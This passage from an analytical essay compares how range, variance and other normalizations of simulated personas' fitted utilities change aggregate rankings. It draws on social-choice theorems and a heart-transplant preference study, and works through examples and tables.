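Under variance normalization, P2's weight is 2.50 and P3's is 2.04. The difference, 0.46, is more than P1's preference for B over C, which is now worth 0.27, so C wins. P2 gains weight over P3 because it has one favourite instead of two. For a persona that gives k of the m outcomes a utility of 1 and the rest 0, the distance from worst to best after variance normalization is

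m / √[k(m − k)]

which is 2.50 for one favourite out of five and 2.04 for two. The effect is much larger on long lists. With the 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used, a persona with a single favourite would have a worst-to-best distance of 22.4, compared with 2 for a persona that liked exactly half the list. P1 benefits as well, since A stands so far above its other outcomes. Its distance is 2.71, the largest of the three, although A gets no help from anyone else.

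MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with moral theories. In what they call a bipolar theory, options cluster at two levels, such as permissible and forbidden. In an outlier theory, most options are nearly equal but a few are far better or far worse. Range normalization gives both theories the same distance from worst to best, whereas variance normalization gives the outlier theory a greater distance. The outlier theory therefore has more influence over decisions about its extreme options, but the bipolar theory has more influence over many ordinary ones. Likewise, variance normalization helps the single-favourite persona only on questions that involve its favourite, because the persona has no preference on any others.

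Max–mean and mean–min also treat favourite and dreaded outcomes differently. If P2 is flipped so that it dreads C and is indifferent among the rest, its utilities become (1, 1, 0, 1, 1). Its mean is then 0.8, so its max–mean scale drops from 0.8 to 0.2 and its weight rises from 1.25 to 5. Max–mean therefore gives a persona with one dreaded outcome four times the weight of a persona with one favourite, and mean–min does the reverse. The flip does not change the range, the standard deviation, the mean difference or the median deviation.

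A persona that barely cares about anything can also change the result. Add a fourth persona, P4 = (0, 0, 0, 0.01, 0). In the raw sums, D rises only from 1.0 to 1.01, and A still wins. After range normalization, P4's preference for D counts as a full unit, so D gets 2.0 and wins. D also wins under variance normalization, with 4.54. In a real fit, a gap of 0.01 could easily be sampling error. If the gap were exactly zero, normalizing would require dividing by zero. MacAskill and colleagues leave a completely indifferent utility function as it is, since it cannot affect the ranking.

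### Averaging weights for heart transplants

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) had to make this kind of choice in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They asked people what the US system for allocating donor hearts should achieve, and described the system's results with six measures: life years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who get a transplant within a year, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups, and the distance that hearts travel. In one question, moving from Option A to Option B raised one-year survival on the waiting list from 53.5% to 67.4% but lowered the transplant rate from 77.1% to 75.2%. Twenty-six members of academic communities finished the survey, each making about 40 such comparisons.

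The researchers put every measure on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher always better, and assumed that each respondent's utility was a weighted sum:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

Zilberstein and colleagues describe scaling each respondent's weights to Euclidean length 1, so that their squares sum to 1, and then taking the mean. They note that the aggregation requires a common normalization, and that the weights could instead be scaled to sum to 1.

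For one respondent the two scalings are interchangeable, but their averages differ. Take two measures and two respondents, a specialist with weights (1, 0) and a generalist with weights (0.5, 0.5):

| | Length 1 | Sum 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Generalist | (0.707, 0.707) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Mean | (0.854, 0.354) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Ratio | 2.41 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

Suppose a policy improves the first measure by 0.10 and worsens the second by 0.27. With length-1 scaling, it changes the average utility by 0.0854 − 0.0955, or about −0.010, so an optimizer would reject it. With sum-1 scaling, the change is 0.075 − 0.0675 = 0.0075, so the optimizer would accept it.

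These scalings correspond to range and variance normalization. In an example with four possible results, neither measure reaches its maximum, only the first does, only the second does, or both do. The specialist's utilities are 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the generalist's are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Both have a range of 1, so weights that sum to 1 are already range-normalized. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.354. Dividing by them turns the weights into (2, 0) and (1.41, 1.41), which average to a ratio of 2.41 to 1. Scaling to length 1 is therefore variance normalization over these four results. It is also variance normalization over any other set of results in which the measures vary independently and by the same amount.

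Variance normalization helps the generalist here, whereas in the five-outcome example it helped the persona with a single favourite. This is because the specialist cares about a single *feature* that half of the results have, so it divides them into two equal clusters. A persona that cares only about abortion policy, for example, might have a single favourite if one listed outcome mentions abortion, but would resemble the specialist if half of them did. Whether caring about one thing earns a persona extra weight therefore depends on how many of the listed outcomes involve it.

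In the heart study, life years had the highest average weight (0.37, after scaling to sum to 1), followed by waiting-list survival (0.28). Distance had the lowest (0.04). The average weight on transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients was 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, which suggests that a few respondents gave that measure a lot of weight while most gave it little. When some respondents concentrate their weight on one measure and others spread it across several, the averages are sensitive to how each respondent's weights are scaled.

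The order of the steps also matters. In the example, scaling each person's weights to sum to 1 and then averaging them gives (0.75, 0.25). Scaling each person's weights to length 1, averaging them, and then rescaling the average to sum to 1 gives (0.71, 0.29).

Zilberstein and colleagues used the averaged utility both to train an allocation policy and to evaluate it. In simulations based on historical US data, their policy achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current system. A different scaling would have changed both the training target and the evaluation metric. But the new policy also beats the current one on five of the six individual measures and does worse only on distance, so much of its advantage would probably remain under a different scaling.

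### When the choice does not matter

If one outcome is best for every persona, it wins under all the rules, including Borda. The rules could still rank the other outcomes differently, and a model trained on the mean-utility target learns the whole ranking. Its preference between the second-best outcome and the third could therefore depend on the rule.

The choice among normalizations also makes no difference when all the personas' utilities have the same shape. Suppose each persona assigns the numbers 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1 to the five outcomes, in its own order and with its own shift and scale. Once the researcher divides by the range, every persona's utilities have a standard deviation of 0.341, so dividing by that too would only multiply all the averages by the same constant. The same is true of the other scales in the table of rules. Raw averaging can still give a different winner because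 the personas' original scales may differ. Borda can too because it ignores the uneven spacing, but it would agree with the normalized averages if the numbers were evenly spaced.

With only two outcomes, every normalization gives the same result as a majority vote, because each persona favors one outcome over the other by the same gap. The nurse and the electrician tied because they favored different outcomes.

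Real utilities will rarely match exactly, but they may come close. If every persona's utilities over 500 outcomes followed a bell curve, each persona's range would be about six standard deviations, give or take roughly a tenth. Range and variance normalization would then give the personas nearly the same relative weights, and the two averages would disagree only about outcomes that were nearly tied. A researcher can check this by dividing each persona's range by its standard deviation. If the ratio is about 6 for some personas and 20 for others, the choice between the two rules could decide many of the contested comparisons.

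## How does the outcome list change the result?

Range and variance normalization both calculate a persona's scale from the outcome list, so adding an outcome can change how much each persona counts. In the earlier example, P1 clearly prefers A, P2 cares only about C, and P3 likes B and D equally. Two small changes to that example produce a different winner.

### Adding an outcome that nobody wants

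Suppose the researcher adds an outcome F, with a utility of 0 for P1 and P2 and −9 for P3. F is worst or tied for worst for everyone, so it cannot win. Range normalization now gives

| Range, with F | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.9 | 1.3 | **2.1** | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |

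When F is added, C wins and B, which won without F, comes third. P3's utilities ran from 0 to 1 before and now run from −9 to 1, so normalizing makes the differences between P3's other utilities ten times smaller. P3's preference for B over C is now worth 0.1 instead of 1, and P1's is also worth 0.1. Their total of 0.2 no longer outweighs P2's preference for C over B, which is still worth 1.

F reduces P3's weight under variance normalization too, from 2.04 to 0.28. C wins as before, but B's score drops from 2.85 to 1.13.

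### Listing an outcome twice

Now go back to the original five outcomes and list C twice, perhaps because two descriptions mean the same thing in different words. Range normalization still picks B, since a copy changes neither the highest utility nor the lowest. Variance normalization gives

| Variance, C listed twice | A | B | C | C again | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2.95 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
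| P2 | 0 | 0 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 0 | 0 |
| P3 | 0 | 2.12 | 0 | 0 | 2.12 | 0 |
| Sum | 2.95 | **3.01** | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.12 | 0 |

and B wins instead of C. On the original list, P2 had more weight than P3 because it had one favourite and P3 had two. Now each likes two outcomes out of six, so their weights are equal and they cancel out, leaving P1's slight preference for B to decide. Oddly, the copy hurts C. Anyone who wanted C to lose could add a paraphrase of it to the list.

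### Irrelevant alternatives

*Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2026) reports that the economist Kenneth Arrow called range normalization "extremely unsatisfactory" in 1951 because it lets outcomes like F affect the ranking of the others. His principle, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that society's ranking of two options depend only on people's preferences between those two.

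*Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) calls this condition "an unfortunate idea" when applied to ethical aggregation, and criticizes positivism for leaving economists without an accepted language for richer information about utility. I think F shows why this disagreement matters.

When we learn that P3 would lose nine units from F, we learn that P3's preference for B over C is small compared with P3's aversion to F. With no other evidence of intensity, that might be a reason to give the preference less weight, but only if different personas' ranges are comparable. P3 could just as well feel strongly about B and even more strongly about F.

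No rule that takes its scales from the list can fully satisfy Arrow's principle. Stuart Armstrong points out in *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* that full independence conflicts with symmetry, the requirement that the labels of the options make no difference. Suppose a nurse ranks x first, y second and z third, while an electrician ranks y first, z second and x third. If the list contains only x and y, swapping the labels turns each persona's preferences into the other's, so a rule that treats the personas alike must rank x and y equally. The same is true of a list of x and z. On a list of y and z, y ranks higher because both personas prefer it. If removing an outcome never changed the ranking of the rest, x would have to tie with both y and z on the full list even though y ranks above z, which is impossible.

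Changing the outcome list does not affect the raw mean if the fitting program has not standardized the means, because the raw mean's scales come from outside the list. A still has the highest raw mean after either change.

### Armstrong's weaker tests

Since full independence was out of reach, Armstrong checked five normalizations against weaker requirements:

| Normalization | Reflection | Cloning indifference | Weak irrelevance | Strong irrelevance |
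|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Max–mean | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Mean–min | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Mean difference | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Variance | passes | fails | passes | fails |

In his setting, an agent is unsure which of several utility functions is its own. It normalizes them over its strategies, which are complete plans for what to do after each possible observation. Reflection requires that negating a utility function leave its scale unchanged. Cloning indifference requires that deleting one of two strategies make no difference if every utility function values them equally. Variance normalization violates cloning indifference in the example with the duplicate of C.

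The irrelevance tests concern observations that make no difference to value under any utility function. Suppose the agent will see a red, amber or green light, each with probability 1/3. Its options after red match its options after amber, and matching options have the same value under every utility function. Strong irrelevance requires that nothing change if amber becomes impossible and red's probability rises to 2/3. Weak irrelevance requires this only when there is no third possibility, such as green.

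Variance normalization fails the strong test. Suppose a utility function depends only on what the agent does after red or amber, and the standard deviation over the options after each light is 1. A strategy's expected utility is one third of the combined value of its red and amber choices. Over all strategies, the standard deviation is √2/3, or 0.47, because good choices after one light partly offset bad choices after the other. Without amber, the standard deviation is 2/3, or 0.67, so normalization gives the function almost 30% less weight. A function that depends only on the choice after green keeps the same weight. Normalizing by range avoids this problem because the best strategy makes the best choice after both lights and the worst strategy makes the worst.

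Range normalization therefore passes all four tests, yet F changes its winner. These results are consistent because F is neither a copy of another outcome nor a detail that nobody cares about, since P3 cares about it a great deal. One reader commenting on *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* pointed out that someone could rig the result against a moral theory by adding impossible outcomes that are extremely good or bad according to that theory but nearly neutral according to its rival.

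### From a kayak to an asteroid

Mazeika and colleagues used a list that includes both a kayak and an asteroid impact. Most personas would presumably put the asteroid at or near the bottom, so range normalization would measure a persona's preference on a carbon tax as a fraction of the distance between global devastation and the best outcome on the list.

That distance is also hard to estimate. As shown earlier, no finite utility gap best fits a unanimous preference between two outcomes. The condition for a whole list goes back to L. R. Ford in 1957, and *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) turns it into a practical check. Finite estimates exist only if the outcomes cannot be split into two groups where one group won every comparison with the other. An asteroid that loses every comparison is the losing group by itself. Butler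 and Whelan add that an iterative fitting program will then converge slowly, if at all. The asteroid's reported utility may therefore depend on when the program stopped.

Nearly unanimous answers do give a finite estimate, but an imprecise one. In *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, Bong and Rinaldo (2021) analyse the error in such cases using Fisher information, which measures how much the data reveal about a quantity. In the Bradley–Terry model, the Fisher information from one answer about the utility gap is P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the first outcome wins. That is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair but about 0.001 when one outcome wins 99.9% of the time, so the lopsided pair needs about 250 times as many answers for the same precision.

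The way Mazeika and colleagues choose pairs may make this worse. Their program first compares each outcome with two others, then favours pairs with similar fitted utilities. An outcome far below all the rest has no close neighbours, so the program would seldom pick it again. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* instead compares every item with five others in each of five rounds, which guarantees some comparisons even for the extremes.

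An error in an extreme utility changes a persona's weight much more under range normalization than under standard-deviation normalization. Suppose a persona's other 499 utilities have a standard deviation of 1 and run from −3 to 3. If the fit puts the asteroid at −10 instead of −5, the range grows from 8 to 13, and dividing by it cuts the persona's weight on every other question by 38%. The standard deviation grows only from 1.02 to 1.09, so dividing by it cuts that weight by about 6%.

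A prior can limit the error. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) finds that unanimous answers tend to make fitted distances too large, and reduces this bias with a prior based on how far apart a randomly chosen pair is likely to be. Such a prior is sensible for one persona's scores. But when the data hardly constrain the asteroid's position, the prior largely determines the persona's range, and therefore its weight in the average.

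Variance normalization is affected less by the asteroid but more by the rest of the list. Of the 20 example outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues give, seven are things "you receive", including $10, $500,000 and a horse. A persona that cares a lot about possessions would have a large standard deviation over such a list, so its preferences about the carbon tax would count for less. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* uses a different bank of 500 concepts, which could give the same persona a different weight.

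### Choosing what to normalize over

One remedy is to calculate each persona's scale over a fixed reference list of outcomes and keep that scale even if the researcher adds outcomes later. Economists have proposed very broad lists for this purpose. According to Gonczarowski and Segev, Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens wanted a universal set that contains each person's best and worst alternative, and Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura included the death of everyone in society. A fixed list makes results reproducible and prevents later tampering, but we still don't know which list is right. Range normalization picks C if the list includes F and B if it doesn't. Broad lists also rely on the extremes that are hardest to estimate.

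Restricting the list to achievable options would remove the asteroid, but what is achievable changes from one decision to the next. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* calls a rule narrow if it recalculates the scales for each decision, and shows that all narrow rules can produce cycles. For example, when there are only two options at a time, every normalization amounts to a majority vote. If three personas rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A narrow rule also gives each persona the same influence in every decision, even one it hardly cares about. MacAskill and colleagues therefore prefer broad rules, which use the same scales for all decisions, although they concede that these are harder to apply.

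Broad rules based on the variance need a probability measure, which specifies how much each option counts. A measure can prevent duplicates from changing the result. If the two copies of C share the probability that C had alone, C wins again. A measure can also limit the influence of catastrophes. If F has a probability of 0.1% and the other five outcomes share the rest equally, P3's standard deviation is 0.57, compared with 0.49 without F and 3.53 when all six count equally. The measure doesn't change the range, because F sets the minimum however improbable it is.

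It is difficult to decide whose probabilities to use. If they are the decision-maker's current beliefs, the weights change with new evidence. MacAskill and colleagues propose using the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the beliefs held before any evidence, which stays constant. For simulated citizens, someone would have to choose one prior for all of them, and it is hard to assign a prior probability to an outcome such as receiving a kayak.

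*Best utility normalisation method to date?* finds a similar weakness in max–mean normalization, which compares an agent's best policy with a random one, because "random" is not well defined. One substitute for the random policy is to let a randomly picked persona choose its favourite outcome. Each persona's scale then runs from the expected result of that choice to its own best outcome. This method picks B in the original example, and neither F nor the copy of C changes any score. But it gives more weight to personas with popular favourites, since the expected result is already close to their best outcome. If all the personas share a favourite, every scale is zero.

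Quantile ranges replace the maximum and minimum with, say, the 95th and 5th percentiles. On a list of 500 outcomes, the exact utility of an extreme outcome, such as an asteroid strike, then doesn't affect the scale, and the utilities that do affect it are estimated from less lopsided comparisons. But quantile ranges can fail for personas with narrow interests. If a persona likes 20 of the 500 outcomes equally and doesn't care about the rest, both percentiles fall among the outcomes it doesn't care about, so its scale is zero. In practice, estimation noise would make the scale slightly larger than zero, and dividing by it would give the persona enormous weight. Duplicate outcomes can also shift the percentiles.

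### Normalizing over undominated outcomes

Gonczarowski and Segev have a more principled way to exclude outcomes like F. They call an option dominated if some other option, or a lottery over options, is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The options that remain form the Pareto frontier, and each person's utilities are scaled so that the worst point on the frontier scores 0 and the best scores 1. The score of an option x is then

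V(x) = average over persons i of [uᵢ(x) − minᵢ] / [maxᵢ − minᵢ]

where minᵢ and maxᵢ are person i's lowest and highest utilities on the frontier. An option's social inefficiency is the difference between its score and the highest score available.

In the example, B dominates D, E and F, which leaves A, B and C. P1's worst outcome among these is C, at 0.6, so P1's range is 2.4 instead of 3. The normalized utilities are

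| Frontier range | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| P2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| Sum | 1 | **1.125** | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −9.25 |

B wins, and the other five columns would be identical without F. Listing C twice would not change them either.

Gonczarowski and Segev prove that, apart from the choice of unit, this is the only measure of inefficiency that meets six axioms. One axiom, a restricted form of independence, requires that removing options not change the differences in inefficiency among the rest, as long as everyone's best option and worst undominated option stay as good as before. The other axioms include treating individuals alike and counting a lottery's inefficiency as the expected inefficiency of its results. The theorem assumes von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which a Thurstonian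 fit only approximates.

Undominated outcomes can still change the winner. Suppose F is replaced with an outcome G that P3 dreads just as much, at −9, but that P1 likes slightly more than A, at 3.1 against 3, while P2 remains at 0. Nothing dominates G, because no other option is as good for P1. P3's range is therefore 10 again, and C wins with 1.90, ahead of A with 1.86 and B with 1.12. With more personas, it is more likely that at least one has such a preference, or appears to because of an error in the fit. If one persona out of 200 ranked the asteroid first, the asteroid would be on the frontier and would set the bottom of the scale for every persona that ranked it last.

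## Why give every persona the same range or the same variance?

Debates about which outcomes should set the scale, like the one Gonczarowski and Segev try to settle with the Pareto frontier, assume that personas' scales should be equal in some sense. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* distinguishes three possible reasons. People's utilities might really have equal ranges or variances, so that normalizing reflects a real fact about them. Or some people might care more than others, but fairness might require us to ignore this so that a "utility monster" with extremely strong preferences can't dictate every choice. Or there might be no fact about who cares more, but a group that has to decide would still need a common scale. An argument for equal scales can succeed on one of these readings and fail on another.

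### Axioms for equal ranges

Under Harsanyi's theorem, social preferences must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities, but the theorem does not determine the weights. Relative utilitarianism sets them by scaling each person's utilities from 0 to 1 before summing. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) prove in *Relative Utilitarianism* that, for preferences over lotteries, this is the only rule that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Arrow's axioms.

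The main thing they weaken is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Their reason concerns evidence. To learn that one person prefers x to y more strongly than another prefers y to x, we have to see how both people compare x and y with other options. A rule that responds to intensity must therefore look beyond the pair. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, gives an example with two people and three options:

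| | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 0 | α |
| Second person | 0 | 1 | α |

Arrow's full condition requires the same social ranking for every α between 0 and 1, because changing α changes nobody's ordering. Relative utilitarianism gives f and g a total of 1 each and h a total of 2α, so the compromise h comes first if α is above one half and last if it is below, which seems right.

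Only part of Arrow's condition survives, as an axiom that preferences about redundant options must not affect how society ranks the rest. An option is redundant if everyone is indifferent between it and some lottery over the remaining options. Outcome F in the earlier example is not redundant, since no lottery over A to E is as bad for P3, so the axiom permits F to change the winner. But a second copy of C is redundant, and adding it changed the winner under variance normalization, so variance normalization breaks the axiom.

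Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give a shorter derivation of the rule. They start from Harsanyi's premises: individuals and society obey the axioms of expected utility, and society prefers one lottery to another if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other. They also assume that for each person there is some pair of lotteries between which only that person has a preference. To measure how strongly someone prefers p to q, they find the chance of getting that person's best outcome, with their worst outcome otherwise, that would be as good for them as each lottery. The strength of preference is the difference between the two probabilities. They then add an impartiality axiom: if only two people have a preference between p and q, and their preferences are opposite and equally strong, society must be indifferent.

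The proof then takes a few lines. Let wⱼ and wₖ be the weights of two people in Harsanyi's sum, measured on the 0–1 scale, and let d be the strength of their opposed preferences. Society's indifference means that

wⱼd − wₖd = 0

so wⱼ = wₖ. The same holds for every pair of people, so all the weights are equal.

The ranges are equal because of how Karni and Weymark define strength. If they had measured it in standard deviations of a person's utility, the same proof would have produced variance normalization. They acknowledge that their measure treats people as equally capable of well-being "even if they do not" have equal capacities, and they follow the economist Lionel Robbins in calling this an ethical postulate, not a scientific finding.

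Edi Karni's earlier derivation, from 1998, introduces the assumption at a different point. As Karni and Weymark describe it, he assumes that people have the same level of utility when each has the same chance of getting their own best outcome and otherwise gets their worst. He then requires society to be indifferent about which of two people receives the same gain. He divides each person's weight by their utility range instead of rescaling the utilities, which is equivalent.

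Segal (2000), in *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad*, considers how to divide a society's resources. His key axiom is that giving everything to one person is equally bad whoever that person is. Each person's utility is then weighted by 1 divided by the greatest utility they could get from those resources. If having nothing is worth 0, the dictator's weighted utility is 1 and everyone else's is 0, so all dictatorships have the same total.

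Brandl extends relative utilitarianism to people who disagree about facts. Four of his six axioms are mild: society is indifferent if everyone is, nobody can impose their beliefs on society, small changes in individual preferences don't cause jumps in social ones, and everyone counts alike. The fifth is a version of the axiom about redundant options. Under the last, if society is indifferent between two options, and a person who was indifferent about everything comes to prefer one of them, society should prefer it too. He applies this only where that person's beliefs and society's agree on the probability of each outcome under each option. The only rule that meets all six axioms is to average people's beliefs and sum their 0–1 utilities.

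The restriction matters because people can agree for incompatible reasons. In another of Brandl's examples, option f leads to a in one state of the world and b in the other, while option g always leads to c.

| | Chance of first state | a | b | c | Expected utility of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second person | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The first person is indifferent between f and g, and the second prefers f. But each likes f because they expect it to produce their own favourite outcome, and they can't both be right to be so confident. Brandl's rule gives each state a 50% chance and adds the utilities, so f scores 1 and g scores 1.7.

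Simulated citizens can also disagree in both their beliefs and their values. A persona's answer about a carbon tax depends on how it expects the tax to affect prices and emissions, and on how much it values each. Fitting utilities to forced choices combines these expectations and values into one number. To apply Brandl's rule, a researcher would have to ask the personas about probabilities separately.

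### From lotteries to an outcome list

All these derivations concern preferences over lotteries or uncertain prospects drawn from a fixed set of possibilities. Someone who divides a persona's fitted utilities by their range over a questionnaire does the same arithmetic but lacks most of the premises used in the derivations.

For one thing, the utilities may be the wrong kind. Relative utilitarianism uses lottery utilities, and Thurstonian utilities can produce a different winner. In the earlier comparison of lotteries and choice noise, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, one person's middle outcome was worth 0.6 by the lottery method and about 0.75 by a Thurstonian fit. Suppose a second person has the opposite best and worst outcomes and values the middle one at 0.3 by either method. The two extreme outcomes then total 1 each. The middle outcome totals 0.9 with lottery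 utilities and loses, but about 1.05 with Thurstonian utilities and wins.

In the theorems, the fixed set contains the alternatives that society is ranking. An outcome list is only a researcher's sample of things to ask about, and no axiom requires the best and worst items on a questionnaire to count equally for everyone.

Karni and Weymark's assumption that everyone has a pair of lotteries to themselves also limits the number of personas. It requires that no persona's utilities be a weighted sum of the other personas' utilities plus a constant. With m outcomes, this can hold for at most m − 1 personas, so their theorem would not cover an assembly of 1,000 personas with a list of 500 outcomes, however diverse the assembly was.

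### Equal say and equal variance

The case for variance normalization starts from what MacAskill and colleagues call the principle of equal say. Under this principle, two moral theories that someone finds equally credible should have equal influence over that person's decisions. Applied to personas, it would give each one equal influence over the average.

They first argue from cases. In one, Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. She can save her family from a murderer at her door by lying. Range normalization makes the lie as bad on the absolutist theory as the greatest possible loss on the utilitarian one, so her 1% credence is enough to forbid it. In a simulated assembly, a single absolutist among a hundred personas could override the rest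 in the same way.

Variance normalization weakens the absolutist but doesn't always save Sophie's family. Suppose the lie would save four lives, and the absolutist theory forbids half of all options, which puts forbidden and permitted options two standard deviations apart. If σ is the standard deviation of the utilitarian values, measured in lives, Sophie should lie only if

0.99 × 4/σ > 0.01 × 2

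which requires σ to be less than about 200 lives. If many of the options affect thousands of people, she should still tell the murderer the truth.

Their first formal argument is geometric. Abram Demski's *comparing utilities* traces this way of defending the rule to a 2013 paper by Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of MacAskill's co-authors. Treat a persona's utilities for m outcomes as the coordinates of a point in m-dimensional space. A persona that is indifferent between all the outcomes has equal coordinates, so it lies on the diagonal line where every coordinate is the same, and it has no effect on the ranking. The further a persona is from that line, the more it can alter the result. With two outcomes, utilities of (3, 4) are 0.71 from the line and utilities of (−4, 1) are 3.54 from it. In general, the distance is

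√[Σ(u(x) − mean)²] = √m × standard deviation

Since √m is the same for everyone, equal standard deviations put all the personas at equal distances.

This argument uses ordinary straight-line distance. If we instead add up the differences in each coordinate, equal distances mean equal median deviations. If we take only the largest difference, equal distances mean equal ranges, so the same argument supports range normalization. MacAskill and colleagues prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but they concede that it isn't obviously the right choice.

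The second argument from MacAskill and colleagues uses voting power, the chance that one more vote would decide an election. A persona given a tiny amount of extra weight can reverse the order of two outcomes only if they are almost tied, and the chance of a tie close enough to reverse is proportional to the utility gap g that the persona sees between them. If it succeeds, it gains g, so its expected gain is proportional to g². Averaging g² over pairs of outcomes gives a multiple of the variance. Counting only the chance of success, and not the size of the gain, gives the mean difference instead. MacAskill and colleagues think the gain should count, and they tentatively favour variance.

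The argument assumes that we know nothing in advance about the other preferences, so every pair of outcomes is equally likely to be nearly tied. That is reasonable when designing a constitution, but a researcher who has already fitted 200 personas knows which pairs are nearly tied, and a given persona may have strong views about those pairs or none.

A short calculation shows what equal variance achieves directly. Let v₁ to vₙ be the personas' utilities after any rescaling, and let S be their sum. One measure of a persona's influence is how closely S follows its utilities across the outcome list, which we can express as a covariance:

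Cov(vᵢ, S) = Var(vᵢ) + Σ Cov(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over all j other than i

If the personas' utilities are uncorrelated, each persona's covariance with the total is its own variance. Suppose one of 100 uncorrelated personas has a standard deviation of 10 and the rest have 1. Its correlation with the total is 0.71, while each of the others' is 0.07. After variance normalization, each of the 100 has a correlation of 0.10 with the total.

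In practice, personas' utility functions are correlated. In Mazeika and colleagues' comparison of simulated politicians, the correlation was 0.98 between Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 between Sanders and Trump. If we assume 0.13 for Ocasio-Cortez and Trump as well, the sum of the three normalized utility functions correlates at 0.90 with Sanders's and Ocasio-Cortez's and at 0.54 with Trump's. The three still have equal say, because removing any one of them would change the sum by a vector of the same length. The sum correlates more with Sanders's and Ocasio-Cortez's utilities because those two agree with each other.

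Agreement among personas is a problem if it comes from the simulator, as it seems to in Jang and colleagues' study, where the personas were far too uniform. Normalization does not remove an opinion that the simulator gives to everyone. With 200 personas, each scaled to a variance of 1, and an average correlation of 0.5, a typical persona's covariance with the total is 1 + 199 × 0.5 = 100.5, and only 1 of that is its own variance.

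Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman introduced the rule to machine learning in 2021 as variance voting. They trained agents on small simulated trolley problems, scored the available actions under several ethical theories, and divided each theory's scores by a measure of their spread before adding them.

In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong writes that his project with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord failed "in a certain sense" because they found no normalization that was clearly best. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that variance normalization can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory involved.

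Recalculating the scales for each decision can also leave every persona worse off. For example, suppose there are three personas and three spending bills. Each persona gains 1 from two of the bills and loses 3 from the other, and each bill hurts a different persona. When the only options are to pass or reject a bill, normalizing amounts to a majority vote, so every bill passes by two to one and every persona ends up 1 unit worse off. If the scales stay fixed in the original units, each bill scores 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 and fails. More generally, if a fixed weighted sum favours every choice in a series, the series as a whole can't be worse for everyone. A model trained on one mean-utility target has fixed scales, so this objection applies less to it than to a system that normalizes again for every question.

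### One cause among 500 outcomes

Personas with equal say on average can have very unequal say on a particular question. For example, one persona might care about only one of 500 outcomes, while another likes half of them and dislikes the other half. The table shows the gap between each persona's best and worst outcomes after normalization, and how many even-split personas it would take to cancel out the single-issue persona on a question about the outcome it cares about.

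| Rule | Single-issue persona | Even-split persona | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 22.4 | 2.0 | 11.2 |
| Mean difference | 250 | 2.0 | 125 |
| Median deviation | 500 | 2.0 | 250 |

So under variance normalization, one persona with a cause outvotes 11 others who oppose it as strongly as they oppose anything.

A defender of equal variance would point out that the single-issue persona influences only the pairs that include its cause, which make up 499 of the 124,750 possible pairs, or 0.4%. The even-split persona has a preference in half of all pairs. The average squared gap over every pair is 2.004 for both personas. MacAskill and colleagues explain equal say as an equal amount of credit, which a theory can concentrate on a few options or spread over many, and the single-issue persona has put all of its credit on one outcome.

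I find this only partly convincing. A voter who saves up votes for one issue gives up influence on the others, but a persona indifferent to the other 499 outcomes gives up nothing it values. Its answers also don't show that it cares about its cause more than an ordinary citizen does. Range normalization has the opposite fault, since it gives the even-split persona 125 times as much average influence as the single-issue one, measured by squared gaps. It is hard to say which method is fairer without deciding whether fairness applies to each question or to the whole list.

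### Unequal stakes

Both rules treat the personas as if they all had the same amount at stake in the listed outcomes, which can be badly wrong. Suppose four personas compare a flood wall with a park. One lives by the river and would lose 50 units of welfare without the wall. The others live on a hill and would each gain 1 unit from the park. If these are the only two outcomes, the park wins three to one under either rule, for a net loss of 47 units.

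A longer list would help if it covered what matters most in each person's life. If everyone's best and worst outcomes, in health, war or family income, were 100 units apart, range normalization would make the river persona's preference worth 0.5 and the other three preferences worth 0.03 in total, so the wall would win. Equal ranges are more plausible over everything that can happen to a person than over a list of local projects, but they are still an assumption.

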